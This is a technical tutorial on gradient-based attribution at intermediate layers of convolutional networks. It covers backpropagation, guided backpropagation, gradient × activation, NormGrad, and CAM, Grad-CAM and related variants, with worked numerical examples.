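# Gradient-Based Feature Attribution at the Intermediate Layers of Convolutional Neural Networks

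## Convolutional layers and what it means to attribute a decision to one

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images by passing them through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, called layers, and computing a score for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the millions of numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, until the scores fit the labels of a large set of example images. The trained network may classify well, but a person can't tell why it gave a particular answer by reading its weights.

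Feature attribution techniques recover part of that reason. An attribution takes one output, such as the score for "tiger cat" on one photograph, and assigns an importance score to every pixel of the photograph or to every number inside one of the layers. Gradient-based methods compute these scores from how fast the output changes when the pixels or inner numbers change slightly. Users usually see the result as a heatmap laid over the photograph. Many of these heatmaps come from an intermediate layer, meaning any layer between the image and the class scores. The conclusions such a heatmap supports about the network's decision depend on what the numbers in that layer are and what the network does with them afterwards.

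### From an image to logits

VGG-16 is a good example because its design is regular, with almost all its filters the same size. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the network, and many attribution experiments use it. Its input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, represented as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

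A filter is a small block of weights. In VGG-16 it spans a patch of 3 × 3 locations across all the layer's input grids. The network multiplies each number in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and stores the sum. It then moves the filter one step along and repeats. The sums form a new grid called a channel (many papers say "feature map"). Each number in a channel is a unit, identified by its channel and location. Because the weights are the same at every location, a filter that gives a large sum on a vertical edge does so wherever such an edge occurs. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, so it produces 64 channels.

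Each convolution feeds a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without the ReLUs, stacking convolutions would add nothing, because the whole stack would amount to a single weighted sum. After five of the ReLUs, a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, halving the width and height of every channel. Across the network, the number of channels grows from 64 to 512.

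The part of the image that can influence a unit is its receptive field. After one 3 × 3 convolution the field is 3 pixels wide, after two it is 5. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general rule: a layer whose filters are k wide adds k − 1 times the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring units of the layer below. Each pooling step doubles that distance, so the fields grow quickly. For the last convolution before each of VGG-16's pooling steps, the rule gives these sizes:

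| Block | Grid | Channels | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 | 64 | 5 |
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 128 | 14 |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 40 |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 92 |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 196 |

A field of 196 pixels covers most of the image. For ResNet-50, a deeper network, Araujo and colleagues report 483 pixels, so on an image of the same size every unit at the end of its convolutional part can in principle respond to every pixel. But pixels near the centre of the field count more, because they reach the unit by more paths. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that the effective field has a Gaussian shape and fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. This concentration near the centre is the main justification for treating a unit's place in the grid as a place in the image, though the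 correspondence is only rough.

After the last pooling step, VGG-16 holds 512 channels of 7 × 7 units. The three fully connected layers of its classification head turn these into 4,096 numbers, then another 4,096, and finally 1,000 logits, one for each class. Each number in these layers is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer below. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The resulting values are positive and add up to one, so people treat them as probabilities. The network's decision, in the ordinary sense, is the class with the largest logit.

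### The gradient, at every layer at once

Suppose a unit in the last convolutional layer has the value 2.00 and the logit for "tiger cat" is 11.00. If we raise the unit to 2.01, keep the rest of its layer fixed, and rerun the remaining layers, the logit rises to 11.03. The ratio of the two changes, 0.03 / 0.01 = 3, approximates the derivative of the logit with respect to that unit. The gradient at a layer is the list of these derivatives, one per unit.

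Nudging units one at a time would be slow, because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 units and each would need its own run. Backpropagation finds all the derivatives in one backward pass. It starts at the output, where the derivative of the logit with respect to itself is 1, and works towards the image, computing each layer's gradient from the gradient of the layer above and the operation that connects the two. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) sets out the steps. At a convolution, the gradient from above passes through a flipped copy of the same filter. At a ReLU, it passes through only where the ReLU's input was positive. At a max-pooling layer, it goes to the unit that held the largest value, and the other units in the block get zero. Since the pass crosses every layer on its way to the pixels, it yields the gradient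 at each layer without extra computation.

Simonyan and colleagues approximated the class score near a given image as a weighted sum of the pixel values, using the score's derivatives with respect to the pixels as weights. They took the size of each weight as the pixel's importance. The approximation is good only near that image. A gradient at an inner layer has the same limit, because it describes how the score responds to small changes around the units' current values.

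### Cutting the network in two

To attribute a decision to an intermediate layer, cut the network at that layer. Let f be the function from the image x to the chosen output, and write

f(x) = g(h(x)), or f = g∘h for short,

where h computes the layer's activations (the values of its units) from the image, and g computes the output from those activations. Attributing the output to the layer means explaining g, with h(x) as its input. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, call such a cut a slice, and for a single image their measure of a unit's influence is simply the derivative of g with respect to that unit, taken at h(x). Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, use the same cut to move methods designed for pixels to any layer. They treat h as preprocessing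 and hand its result to the method as if it were the image.

With the cut after VGG-16's last convolution, h contains thirteen convolutional layers and g contains one pooling step and the head. An attribution at the cut concerns only g, so it can show which of the 100,352 numbers the logit depended on, but not why h gave them those values. If a unit that normally responds to dogs' ears responded this time to a fold in a curtain, the attribution will show that the unit mattered, but not that the curtain caused the response. Attribution at this layer does have advantages over attribution to pixels. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposes that a user can ask whether the floppy ear detected at a position mattered for "Labrador retriever", instead of whether the colour of one pixel there did.

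### A map of places or a ranking of channels

An attribution at a convolutional layer gives one score per unit, S(k, i, j) for channel k at row i and column j. A hundred thousand scores are too many to look at, so people add them up, and they can do so in two directions. Adding over the channels at each location gives a map. Adding over the locations of each channel gives a ranking of channels. A toy layer with two channels and four locations shows how much the direction matters:

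| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Channel total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Channel B | −3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Location total | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The map and the channel ranking summarize the same eight scores. The bottom right corner looks most important on the map, even though the two largest single scores are both at the top left, where they nearly cancel. The ranking puts channel A far ahead but doesn't show that channel B counted against the class in one place and for it in another. It also doesn't show what the top channel responds to, which someone has to find out separately.

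A map from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 × 14 cells. To overlay it on the input image, software enlarges it to the image's size, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a distance-weighted average of the nearest cells. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which weights each channel by its average gradient, enlarges its maps this way, as do Rao and colleagues. Enlargement adds no information, so a contour that seems to follow an animal's back gets its smoothness from the interpolation. The layer supplies one value per block of 16 × 16 pixels, and each value depends on a region up to 196 pixels wide.

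### Which output to explain

The examples so far used a logit as the output. A probability or the difference between two classes' scores would also work, but the resulting maps can be quite different.

Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities. They explained why for a related task, generating an image that maximizes a network's score for a class. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) makes a similar point about explanations. A logit reflects only the evidence for and against its own class, whereas a probability can also drop because the evidence for another class grew stronger. In the paper's examples, the logit maps of similar classes, such as dog breeds, look much alike, but the probability maps do not.

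The chain rule makes the relation exact. Write z_c for the logit of class c, p_c for its probability and a for any unit. Then

∂p_c/∂a = p_c · Σ_k p_k · (∂z_c/∂a − ∂z_k/∂a),

where the sum runs over all classes k. So the gradient of a probability compares the class with its rivals and gives the likeliest rivals the most weight. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that whole Grad-CAM heatmaps obey the same formula, provided one takes them before the final step that removes negative values. In one of Cai's photographs, which contains a cat and a dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer dog. The probability map does not, because the subtraction takes the dog out.

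The formula also shows that probabilities fail when the network is nearly certain, because p_k is then close to zero for every rival and the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the logit map located the animal but the probability map did not.

Attributing logits has its own problem, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret observe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that this amount can be any function of the image, so two networks can agree on every probability for every image and still have entirely different logit gradients. Lerma and Lucas extend the argument to hidden units in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based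 Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). If raising a unit raises every logit equally, the unit has no effect on the probabilities, but the gradient of each logit with respect to it can be any size. Some of what a logit map highlights may therefore have nothing to do with why one class scored higher than another.

Taking the difference between two logits avoids both difficulties. The common amount cancels, and the difference, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, does not flatten out merely because the network is certain. However, someone has to choose the second class. Leino and colleagues made a similar comparison at a layer in the fourth block of VGG-16, using softmax outputs instead of logits. They looked for the channel with the most influence on "sports car" over "convertible" and then traced which pixels drove it. In most of the pictures, these pixels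 showed the top of the car, where a person would also look to tell the two classes apart.

Published work is inconsistent about whether to use logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM code that uses probabilities, although Selvaraju and colleagues specify logits, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) says that attribution methods in general do not clearly distinguish the two. The advice also conflicts. Lerma and Lucas suggest logits for Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish, and probabilities for methods that accumulate gradients along a path from a baseline (a reference input such as a black image). The benchmark found the reverse, with methods of the Grad-CAM type tending to do better with probabilities and path methods with logits. Its measurements probably deserve more weight, since Lerma and Lucas argued from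 derivations and a few example maps, but they come from a single benchmark. Heatmaps should at least be labelled with the output they explain.

### Three families of methods, and where to cut

Once the layer and the output are fixed, the methods differ in how they compute scores from g. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each unit, and often multiply it by the unit's value. Decomposition methods start from the output score and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. Perturbation methods alter or remove parts of the image or the layer and record how the output changes. This takes many runs of the network (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Explainability*).

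Every family of methods requires choosing a layer at which to split the network. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer, expecting it to offer the best compromise between class-level content and spatial detail. Maps from this layer are coarse but tend to highlight recognisable objects. Rao and colleagues object that a method applied so late explains only a fraction of the network, which is much easier than explaining all of it. Moving the split towards the image brings more of the computation into g and makes the map finer, with 56 × 56 cells in the third block of VGG-16 and 224 × 224 in the first. However, the gradient then has to pass through more layers, the units respond to simpler patterns than ears or wheels, and people find the maps harder to read. So when one method's late map looks cleaner than another's early map, the method may be better, or the map may leave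 more of the network unexplained. Only comparing the methods at the same layer can distinguish these two explanations.

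## From the gradient at a layer to an importance score

Some gradient methods change how the signal passes backwards through the ReLUs, so the numbers that reach the layer are no longer derivatives. Others keep the true derivatives but differ in how they combine these with the units' values to produce scores. An example small enough to work by hand shows how much these choices affect the scores.

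### The backward pass on a small example

Take a row of five units with the values (1, 1, 1, 4, 6) and a filter with the weights (1, 2, −1). The filter covers three neighbouring units at a time, so it fits in three positions and gives three sums:

1·1 + 2·1 − 1·1 = 2
1·1 + 2·1 − 1·4 = −1
1·1 + 2·4 − 1·6 = 3

A ReLU turns these into (2, 0, 3), and the layers above compute the logit from them.

Suppose the backward pass reaches a max-pooling layer where one block holds the values 3, 1, 0 and 2, and the derivative of the logit with respect to the block's output is 6. The output is 3. Raising the 2 to 2.1 would not change the output, so the derivative for that unit is zero, as it is for the 1 and the 0. The derivative for the unit holding the 3 is 6. To assign these derivatives, software has to store the position of each block's largest value during the forward pass. Three of every four units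 get a derivative of zero, which is one source of the checkerboard pattern in many gradient maps.

The signals next reach the ReLU. Suppose they are (−4, 5, 6) at its three outputs. The −4 means that a small increase in the first output lowers the logit by four times that amount. The ReLU's inputs were (2, −1, 3). Because the middle input was negative, a small change to it leaves the output at zero and doesn't affect the logit. The ReLU therefore replaces the 5 with 0 and passes back (−4, 0, 6).

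At the convolution, consider the middle unit of the row. It took part in all three sums, with the weight −1 in the first, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Its derivative adds up the three routes:

(−1)·(−4) + 2·0 + 1·6 = 10.

The weights appear here in reverse order, hence the flipped filter. As a check, raising the unit from 1 to 1.1 changes the three sums to 1.9, −0.8 and 3.1. The logit gains 0.4 through the first sum and 0.6 through the third, and dividing the total gain of 1.0 by the increase of 0.1 gives 10. Real layers involve the same calculation on a larger scale. A unit in the last block of VGG-16 that feeds another convolution enters nine sums in each of 512 channels, so its derivative is the sum of 4,608 products.

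The simplest gradient score uses only the size of such derivatives. A colour pixel has three of them, and Simonyan and colleagues took the largest. At an inner layer, the same method takes the largest among the channels at each location. Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether their maps could locate objects. They used the 5% of pixels with the highest scores as a sample of the object and the lowest 30% as a sample of the background, and a colour-based segmentation program labelled the rest. In the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, this procedure had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Unlike the winner's network, theirs was trained only on class labels, not object positions. Its gradient evidently carries information about where the object is, although the segmentation program also contributed to the result.

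### Three rules for the ReLU

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in an image activated a particular unit. Their DeconvNet keeps that unit's activation, sets the rest of its layer to zero, and projects the activation back to the pixels. The nine image patches that most strongly activated one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

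As Simonyan and colleagues pointed out, DeconvNet works the same way as the gradient at convolutions and pooling and differs only at the ReLU, where it applies a ReLU to the backward signal without using the values from the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their reconstruction should not be negative either.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, tried DeconvNet on a network without pooling layers, and for the higher layers it gave no recognisable image structure. They then combined the two conditions. In their method, guided backpropagation, a signal passes a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive and the signal itself is positive. On the small example, with inputs (2, −1, 3) and arriving signals (−4, 5, 6), the three rules give:

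| Rule | A signal passes where | After the ReLU | At the middle unit below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the input was positive | (−4, 0, 6) | 10 |
| DeconvNet | the signal is positive | (0, 5, 6) | 16 |
| Guided backpropagation | both are positive | (0, 0, 6) | 6 |

Only the 10 matches what happened when we raised the unit. DeconvNet's 16 includes a route through a ReLU that was off, so changes along that route could not affect the logit. Guided backpropagation deletes the −4 because it belongs to an output that counts against the class. But the middle unit reduces that output, through its weight of −1, and so helps the class. Deleting the −4 therefore removes four points of support for the class one layer further down. With a dozen ReLUs between the logit and the pixels, such deletions accumulate, and nobody can tell from the final map which ones occurred.

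Springenberg and colleagues noted that the two modified rules compute "an imputed version" of the gradient. They favored guided backpropagation because its pictures looked sharper to them than DeconvNet's, both in their own network and in one trained with pooling from the start. Sharp pictures are weak evidence about how a network reached its decision, and guided backpropagation's maps keep much of their appearance even when random weights replace the trained ones.

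### Sensitivity and contribution

The plain gradient measures sensitivity, meaning how fast the logit changes when a unit changes. People who ask why a network chose a class often want to know something else, namely how much of the present logit is due to the unit. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments. Let the capital after ten years be

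C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂,

with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But of the final $115,000, the first investment supplied $105,000 and the second $10,000. Multiplying each derivative by the amount invested reverses the ranking. Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of score local and the second global, which is slightly confusing, because Nielsen and colleagues, for instance, use "global" for explanations of a whole model.

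The same difference appears with images. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on handwritten digits and explained its answer for a 4. The plain gradient marked the gap between the two upper strokes, where ink would turn the 4 into a 9. The gradient multiplied by the pixel values left the area outside the strokes almost blank, since the pixels there were close to zero. Both maps are right, but the first shows what could change the answer, while the second shows which ink supported it. Likewise, a unit in an inner layer has no contribution if its value is zero, however large its derivative.

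For a network that is not a simple weighted sum, multiplying by the value needs a justification, and a Taylor expansion supplies one. Let aᵢ be the unit's value and g, as before, the function from the layer's activations to the logit. Hold the other units fixed. Near aᵢ, the graph of g looks like a straight line with the slope ∂g/∂aᵢ. Following this line back to zero gives

g(aᵢ = 0) ≈ g(aᵢ) − aᵢ · ∂g/∂aᵢ,

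and therefore

g(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ = 0) ≈ aᵢ · ∂g/∂aᵢ.

The left side is the effect of ablating the unit by setting it to zero, and the right side is gradient × activation. A unit with a value of 2 and a derivative of 3 scores 6, so ablating it should lower a logit of 11 to about 5. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives this interpretation for input pixels, whose values it calls the "signal". *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives the same estimate for a single inner unit, using the training loss instead of the logit.

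The estimate can be badly wrong. Ancona and colleagues give the exact effect of removing one feature as its value times the *average* derivative as the feature moves from zero to that value. Gradient × activation uses the derivative at the end point instead. In the pooling block above, the winning unit has the value 3 and the derivative 6, so it scores 18. But if we lower it to zero, the block's output falls only from 3 to 2, because 2 is the next largest value. If the slope of the layers above stays the same, the logit falls by 6. This matches the exact formula, since the derivative is zero as the unit rises from 0 to 2 and 6 from 2 to 3, which averages to 2, and 3 · 2 = 6. In a network built from ReLUs and max-pooling, the logit is piecewise linear in any single unit, so all of the error comes from points where the slope changes, as it does here at 2.

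Even so, the sum of a layer's scores is related to the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that in a ReLU network without biases (the constants that each filter adds to its sums), the products of gradient and input value add up exactly to the output. With biases, as in VGG-16, they add up to the output minus the biases' contribution. Kindermans and colleagues handle this by treating each bias as an extra input with the constant value 1, which receives its own score.

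*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that, because of biases, no map with one score per input can both meet even a weak requirement of local sensitivity and add up to the change in the output. The proof relies on the fact that a linear model with D inputs has D weights and a bias, so D scores cannot summarize it.

### How well the estimate predicts real ablation

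In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) tested the Taylor estimate because they wanted to shrink networks by deleting the channels that matter least, and trying every deletion is slow. For comparison, they removed each of the 4,224 channels in turn from a VGG-16 retrained to recognise 200 species of birds, and recorded the change in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They then ranked the channels by the size of this change and again by gradient × activation, which they averaged over each channel's locations before dropping the sign.

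Within a layer, the rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.95 in the first layer, 0.54 in the eighth and 0.77 in the last convolutional layer. Ranking channels by their average activation alone gave 0.56. But on AlexNet, an older and shallower network trained on ImageNet, gradient × activation was only slightly better than the size of the filters' weights, at 0.58 compared with 0.57.

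When Molchanov and colleagues ranked the channels from all layers of the bird network together, the correlation dropped to 0.14. It returned to 0.73 after they rescaled the scores within each layer. Raw scores from different layers are therefore not on a common scale, so a channel in the first block with twice the score of a channel in the fifth is not necessarily more important.

These figures support gradient × activation as a rough guide to which channels a network needs. They are less informative about which channels matter for a single decision, because Molchanov and colleagues averaged over many images, used the loss where an explanation would use a logit, and ignored whether a channel helped or hurt.

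### A sum with one term per location

Summing a location's scores over the channels is one of several ways to make a map. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) derive the common ways from a single construction they call extract and aggregate.

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every location, so the gradient for each weight is a sum with one term per location. Each term measures how strongly that location pushes the weight up or down in a training step. The method combines each location's terms into one number.

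A scaling layer, which multiplies each channel k by a weight αₖ, makes the first step easy to follow. Write a(k,u) for the value of channel k at location u, and d(k,u) for the derivative of the output with respect to the scaled unit. If αₖ rises by a tiny amount ε, the unit at u rises by ε·a(k,u), and the output changes by ε·a(k,u)·d(k,u) on that account. Adding up the locations gives

∂L/∂αₖ = Σᵤ d(k,u) · a(k,u),

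where L is the output. Location u supplies one product per channel. For a bias layer, which adds a constant to each channel, the same argument leaves just d(k,u). A 1 × 1 convolution computes every output channel as a weighted sum of all input channels at the same location. Its weight from channel j to channel k receives the term d(k,u)·a(j,u), so each location supplies a square table that pairs every derivative with every activation.

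But users often want a map at a point where the network has no such weights, for example directly after a ReLU. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore imagine a virtual identity layer at that point. It can be a bias layer that adds 0, a scaling layer that multiplies by 1, or a 1 × 1 convolution that copies each channel to itself. Activations and gradients would pass through it unchanged, so it doesn't need to be added to the network. The formulas above give each location's share of the gradient its weights would have.

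The choice of imagined layer and of aggregation then determines the method. In the last column, one location has three channels with the activations (2, 0, 1) and the gradients (3, 5, −4):

| Method | Imagined layer | Terms at the location | Aggregation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | bias | 3, 5, −4 | largest absolute value | 5 |
| Gradient × activation | scaling | 6, 0, −4 | sum | 2 |
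| NormGrad | 1 × 1 convolution | nine products | norm | 15.8 |
| Selective NormGrad | scaling | 6, 0, −4 | norm of the positive terms | 6 |

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed the two NormGrad methods. They wanted an aggregation that works on both tables and lists, so they chose the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a 1 × 1 convolution, the norm of the table can be computed more simply as the norm of the gradients times the norm of the activations, which here is √50 · √5 = √250 ≈ 15.8.

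Rebuffi and colleagues use L for the training loss, while the table assumes L is a logit. The algebra is the same, but a positive product counts in favour of the class when L is its logit and against it when L is the loss.

Their construction covers only methods that don't modify the backward pass, so it excludes DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. It covers Grad-CAM only in certain networks, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all locations before multiplying them by the activations.

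### Four answers about one location

The four scores range from 2 to 15.8 for the same location and gradients, so we explain what someone can learn from each.

The 5 comes from the second channel, whose activation is zero. It is the fastest rate at which the logit would respond to a small change in any one channel at this location. If the pattern this channel detects began to appear there, the logit would rise quickly. The pattern is absent, though, so the 5 does not show that anything at the location supported the decision. The score also does not show whether the logit would rise or fall, since a gradient of −5 would have given the same result.

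The score of 2 estimates how much the logit would fall if we set all three channels at the location to zero. It equals the 6 points for the class minus the 4 against. This score is useful for judging whether the location helped overall, although large opposing scores can cancel, as they did in the toy layer with two channels.

The selective NormGrad score of 6 includes only the supporting contributions. With several supporting channels, the score would be the norm of their contributions, which is smaller than their sum, so it cannot be used to estimate any change in the logit.

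NormGrad's score of 15.8 is the hardest to relate to the decision. It measures how strongly the location would change the weights of an imagined 1 × 1 convolution in one training step. The largest of its nine products, 10, pairs the gradient of the silent second channel with the activation of the first. The network has no such connection, because this layer copies each channel only to itself. A high score therefore marks a location that is both active and sensitive, possibly in different channels, whether it counts for the class or against it. In Rebuffi and colleagues' example photograph of a dog and a cat, the NormGrad maps for the dog's class highlight the cat more strongly than those of gradient × activation or selective NormGrad do.

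The same ordering appears in the pointing game, a localization test that counts a hit when the map's highest point falls on the object or within 15 pixels of it. On ResNet-50, with each method at its best layer, gradient × activation scored 90.2%, selective NormGrad 87.4%, NormGrad 84.6% and the gradient 83.9%. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6%. On VGG-16, the plain gradient did as well as gradient × activation (86.6% against 86.4%), so the advantage of multiplying by the activation depends on the network. A hit shows only that the map peaks on or near the object, not that the network relied on that region.

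Rebuffi and colleagues also tested whether the imagined layer is a fair substitute for a real one. At an existing convolution, NormGrad can use either that layer's own weights and inputs or an identity layer placed just behind it. They computed both maps for 50,000 ImageNet images at nine layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The average rank correlation between the two maps ranged from 94.3% to 99.5%, and the pointing-game scores differed by about half a percentage point. The lowest correlation was at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, where people most often compute maps.

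The two versions agree closely, but some of this agreement is unavoidable because both multiply the same gradient norm by a norm of activations, taken before the convolution in one version and after it in the other. The result justifies using NormGrad at points without weights. It does not test the larger assumption behind the method, that a location which would strongly change the weights in training also mattered for the decision.

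## Weighting feature maps by their gradients: Grad-CAM and its successors

Grad-CAM is the most popular way to turn gradients at a convolutional layer into a map. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (Omae and Takahashi, 2025) reports that it had 31,032 citations by July 2025, more than twice as many as any related method. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all locations of a channel and multiplies every unit in the channel by that average, whereas gradient × activation multiplies each unit by its own derivative.

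Grad-CAM averages the derivatives within each channel. This step goes back to an older method, CAM, for networks in which those derivatives are all equal, so averaging them changes nothing. In other networks the derivatives vary by location, and Grad-CAM can assign importance to a location that had no effect on the decision.

### CAM and its simple head

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, proposed CAM (class activation mapping) for networks with a very simple head. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each channel with the average of its units, and one linear layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. As before, a(k,u) is the value of channel k at location u. Let N be the number of locations and v_k the weight that connects channel k to the class. The logit is

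z = Σ_k v_k · (1/N) Σ_u a(k,u) + bias.

Swapping the two sums gives

z = (1/N) Σ_u M(u) + bias, where M(u) = Σ_k v_k · a(k,u).

M is the CAM map. Because the head is linear, a location's score divided by N is its exact contribution to the logit, positive or negative, without any Taylor approximation.

This exactness applies just to the step from the last convolutional layer to the logit. Each cell of the map still corresponds only roughly to a patch of the image.

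AlexNet and VGG-16 have several fully connected layers instead of this head. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer and the simple head, then retrained the networks. In most cases this raised the classification error by one or two percentage points. Their best network located objects with an error of 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps, and a more elaborate rule for drawing boxes lowered the network's error to 37.1%. However, a map from a modified network explains that network's decisions, and the original network may reach its decisions differently.

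### Grad-CAM as a generalization of CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to avoid the retraining. They replaced v_k with a number that any differentiable head supplies, the average gradient:

w_k = (1/N) Σ_u d(k,u) and M(u) = max(0, Σ_k w_k · a(k,u)),

where d(k,u) is the derivative of the logit with respect to the unit. The final step is a ReLU. It removes locations with a negative total, which Selvaraju and colleagues expected to belong to other classes.

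On a network with CAM's head, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet, Grad-CAM gives CAM's map. Raising one unit by a small amount ε raises its channel's average by ε/N and the logit by v_k · ε/N. The derivative is therefore v_k/N at every location, and so is the average of the derivatives. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map equals the CAM map divided by N, and this factor disappears when software rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. At the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, Grad-CAM therefore has CAM's exact relation to the logit.

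No such identity holds for VGG-16, but Grad-CAM still located objects about as well on the original network as CAM did on the retrained one. Grad-CAM's localization error was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM, when only the top predicted class counted, and 46.4%, compared with 45.1%, when any of the top five counted.

### A location with no effect

Suppose a layer has one channel and two locations, both with an activation of 4, and the head multiplies the first activation by 1 and the second by 0. The logit is 4 whatever the second activation is. The gradients are (1, 0). Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5, multiplies both activations by 0.5 and returns (2, 2), so half of the credit goes to a location that the head does not use. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) classes this as a violation of the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for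 any feature that never affects the output.

The remedy is to leave each gradient where it is. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own derivative and add up the channels:

M(u) = max(0, Σ_k d(k,u) · a(k,u)).

HiResCAM is the same as the previous section's gradient × activation map, apart from the ReLU. LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, also keeps a separate weight for each location but first sets negative derivatives to zero. Both return (4, 0) in the example. Their scores differ when a location contains evidence both for and against the class. If one channel contributes 6 there and another −5, HiResCAM gives the location a score of 1 and LayerCAM a score of 6.

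### Two other ways to average

Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM keep one weight per channel but compute it differently from Grad-CAM. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) noticed that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when an image contains several of the same class. They explain this with an example layer of 80 locations, where three channels detect different parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 locations. Each channel's activation and gradient are both 1 where it detects its part and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the channels weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part nearly vanishes from the map, although its gradients are as large as the others'.

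Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients instead:

w_k = Σ_u α(k,u) · max(0, d(k,u)).

Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the coefficients α from the second and third derivatives of the exponential of the logit. In a network built from ReLUs, however, these higher derivatives are merely powers of the first derivative, and wherever the gradient is positive the formula reduces to

α(k,u) = 1 / (2 + d(k,u) · Σ_v a(k,v)),

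apart from a factor common to all channels. In the example with three parts, this gives weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4. The largest is now less than twice the smallest, where Grad-CAM made it 7.5 times as large. Grad-CAM++ therefore evens out large and small parts, but it has no information about the network beyond the ordinary gradient. The derivation also assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the channels' totals, which is true of CAM's head but not of VGG-16's.

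XGrad-CAM, from 2020, averages the gradients too, but counts each location in proportion to its activation:

w_k = Σ_u a(k,u) · d(k,u) / Σ_u a(k,u).

If we multiply XGrad-CAM's weight by the channel's activations and sum over locations, the denominator cancels and leaves Σ_u a(k,u) · d(k,u). Each channel therefore keeps the total that gradient × activation would give it. Grad-CAM does not preserve these totals, as *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025) also notes. XGrad-CAM spreads each total over the channel's locations in proportion to activation, whether or not the head uses those locations, so it is better suited to ranking channels than to showing which locations matter.

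The table applies the formulas to the example and to a second case with activations (6, 2) and gradients (1, −1). In the second case, the first location adds 6 to the logit and the second subtracts 2.

| Method | Weight on a(k,u) | Varies by location? | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | v_k, from the linear layer | no | not defined | not defined |
| Grad-CAM | average of d(k,·) | no | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
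| Grad-CAM++ | weighted sum of positive d(k,·) | no | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| XGrad-CAM | average of d(k,·), weighted by activation | no | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| HiResCAM | d(k,u) | yes | (4, 0) | (6, 0) |
| LayerCAM | max(0, d(k,u)) | yes | (4, 0) | (6, 0) |

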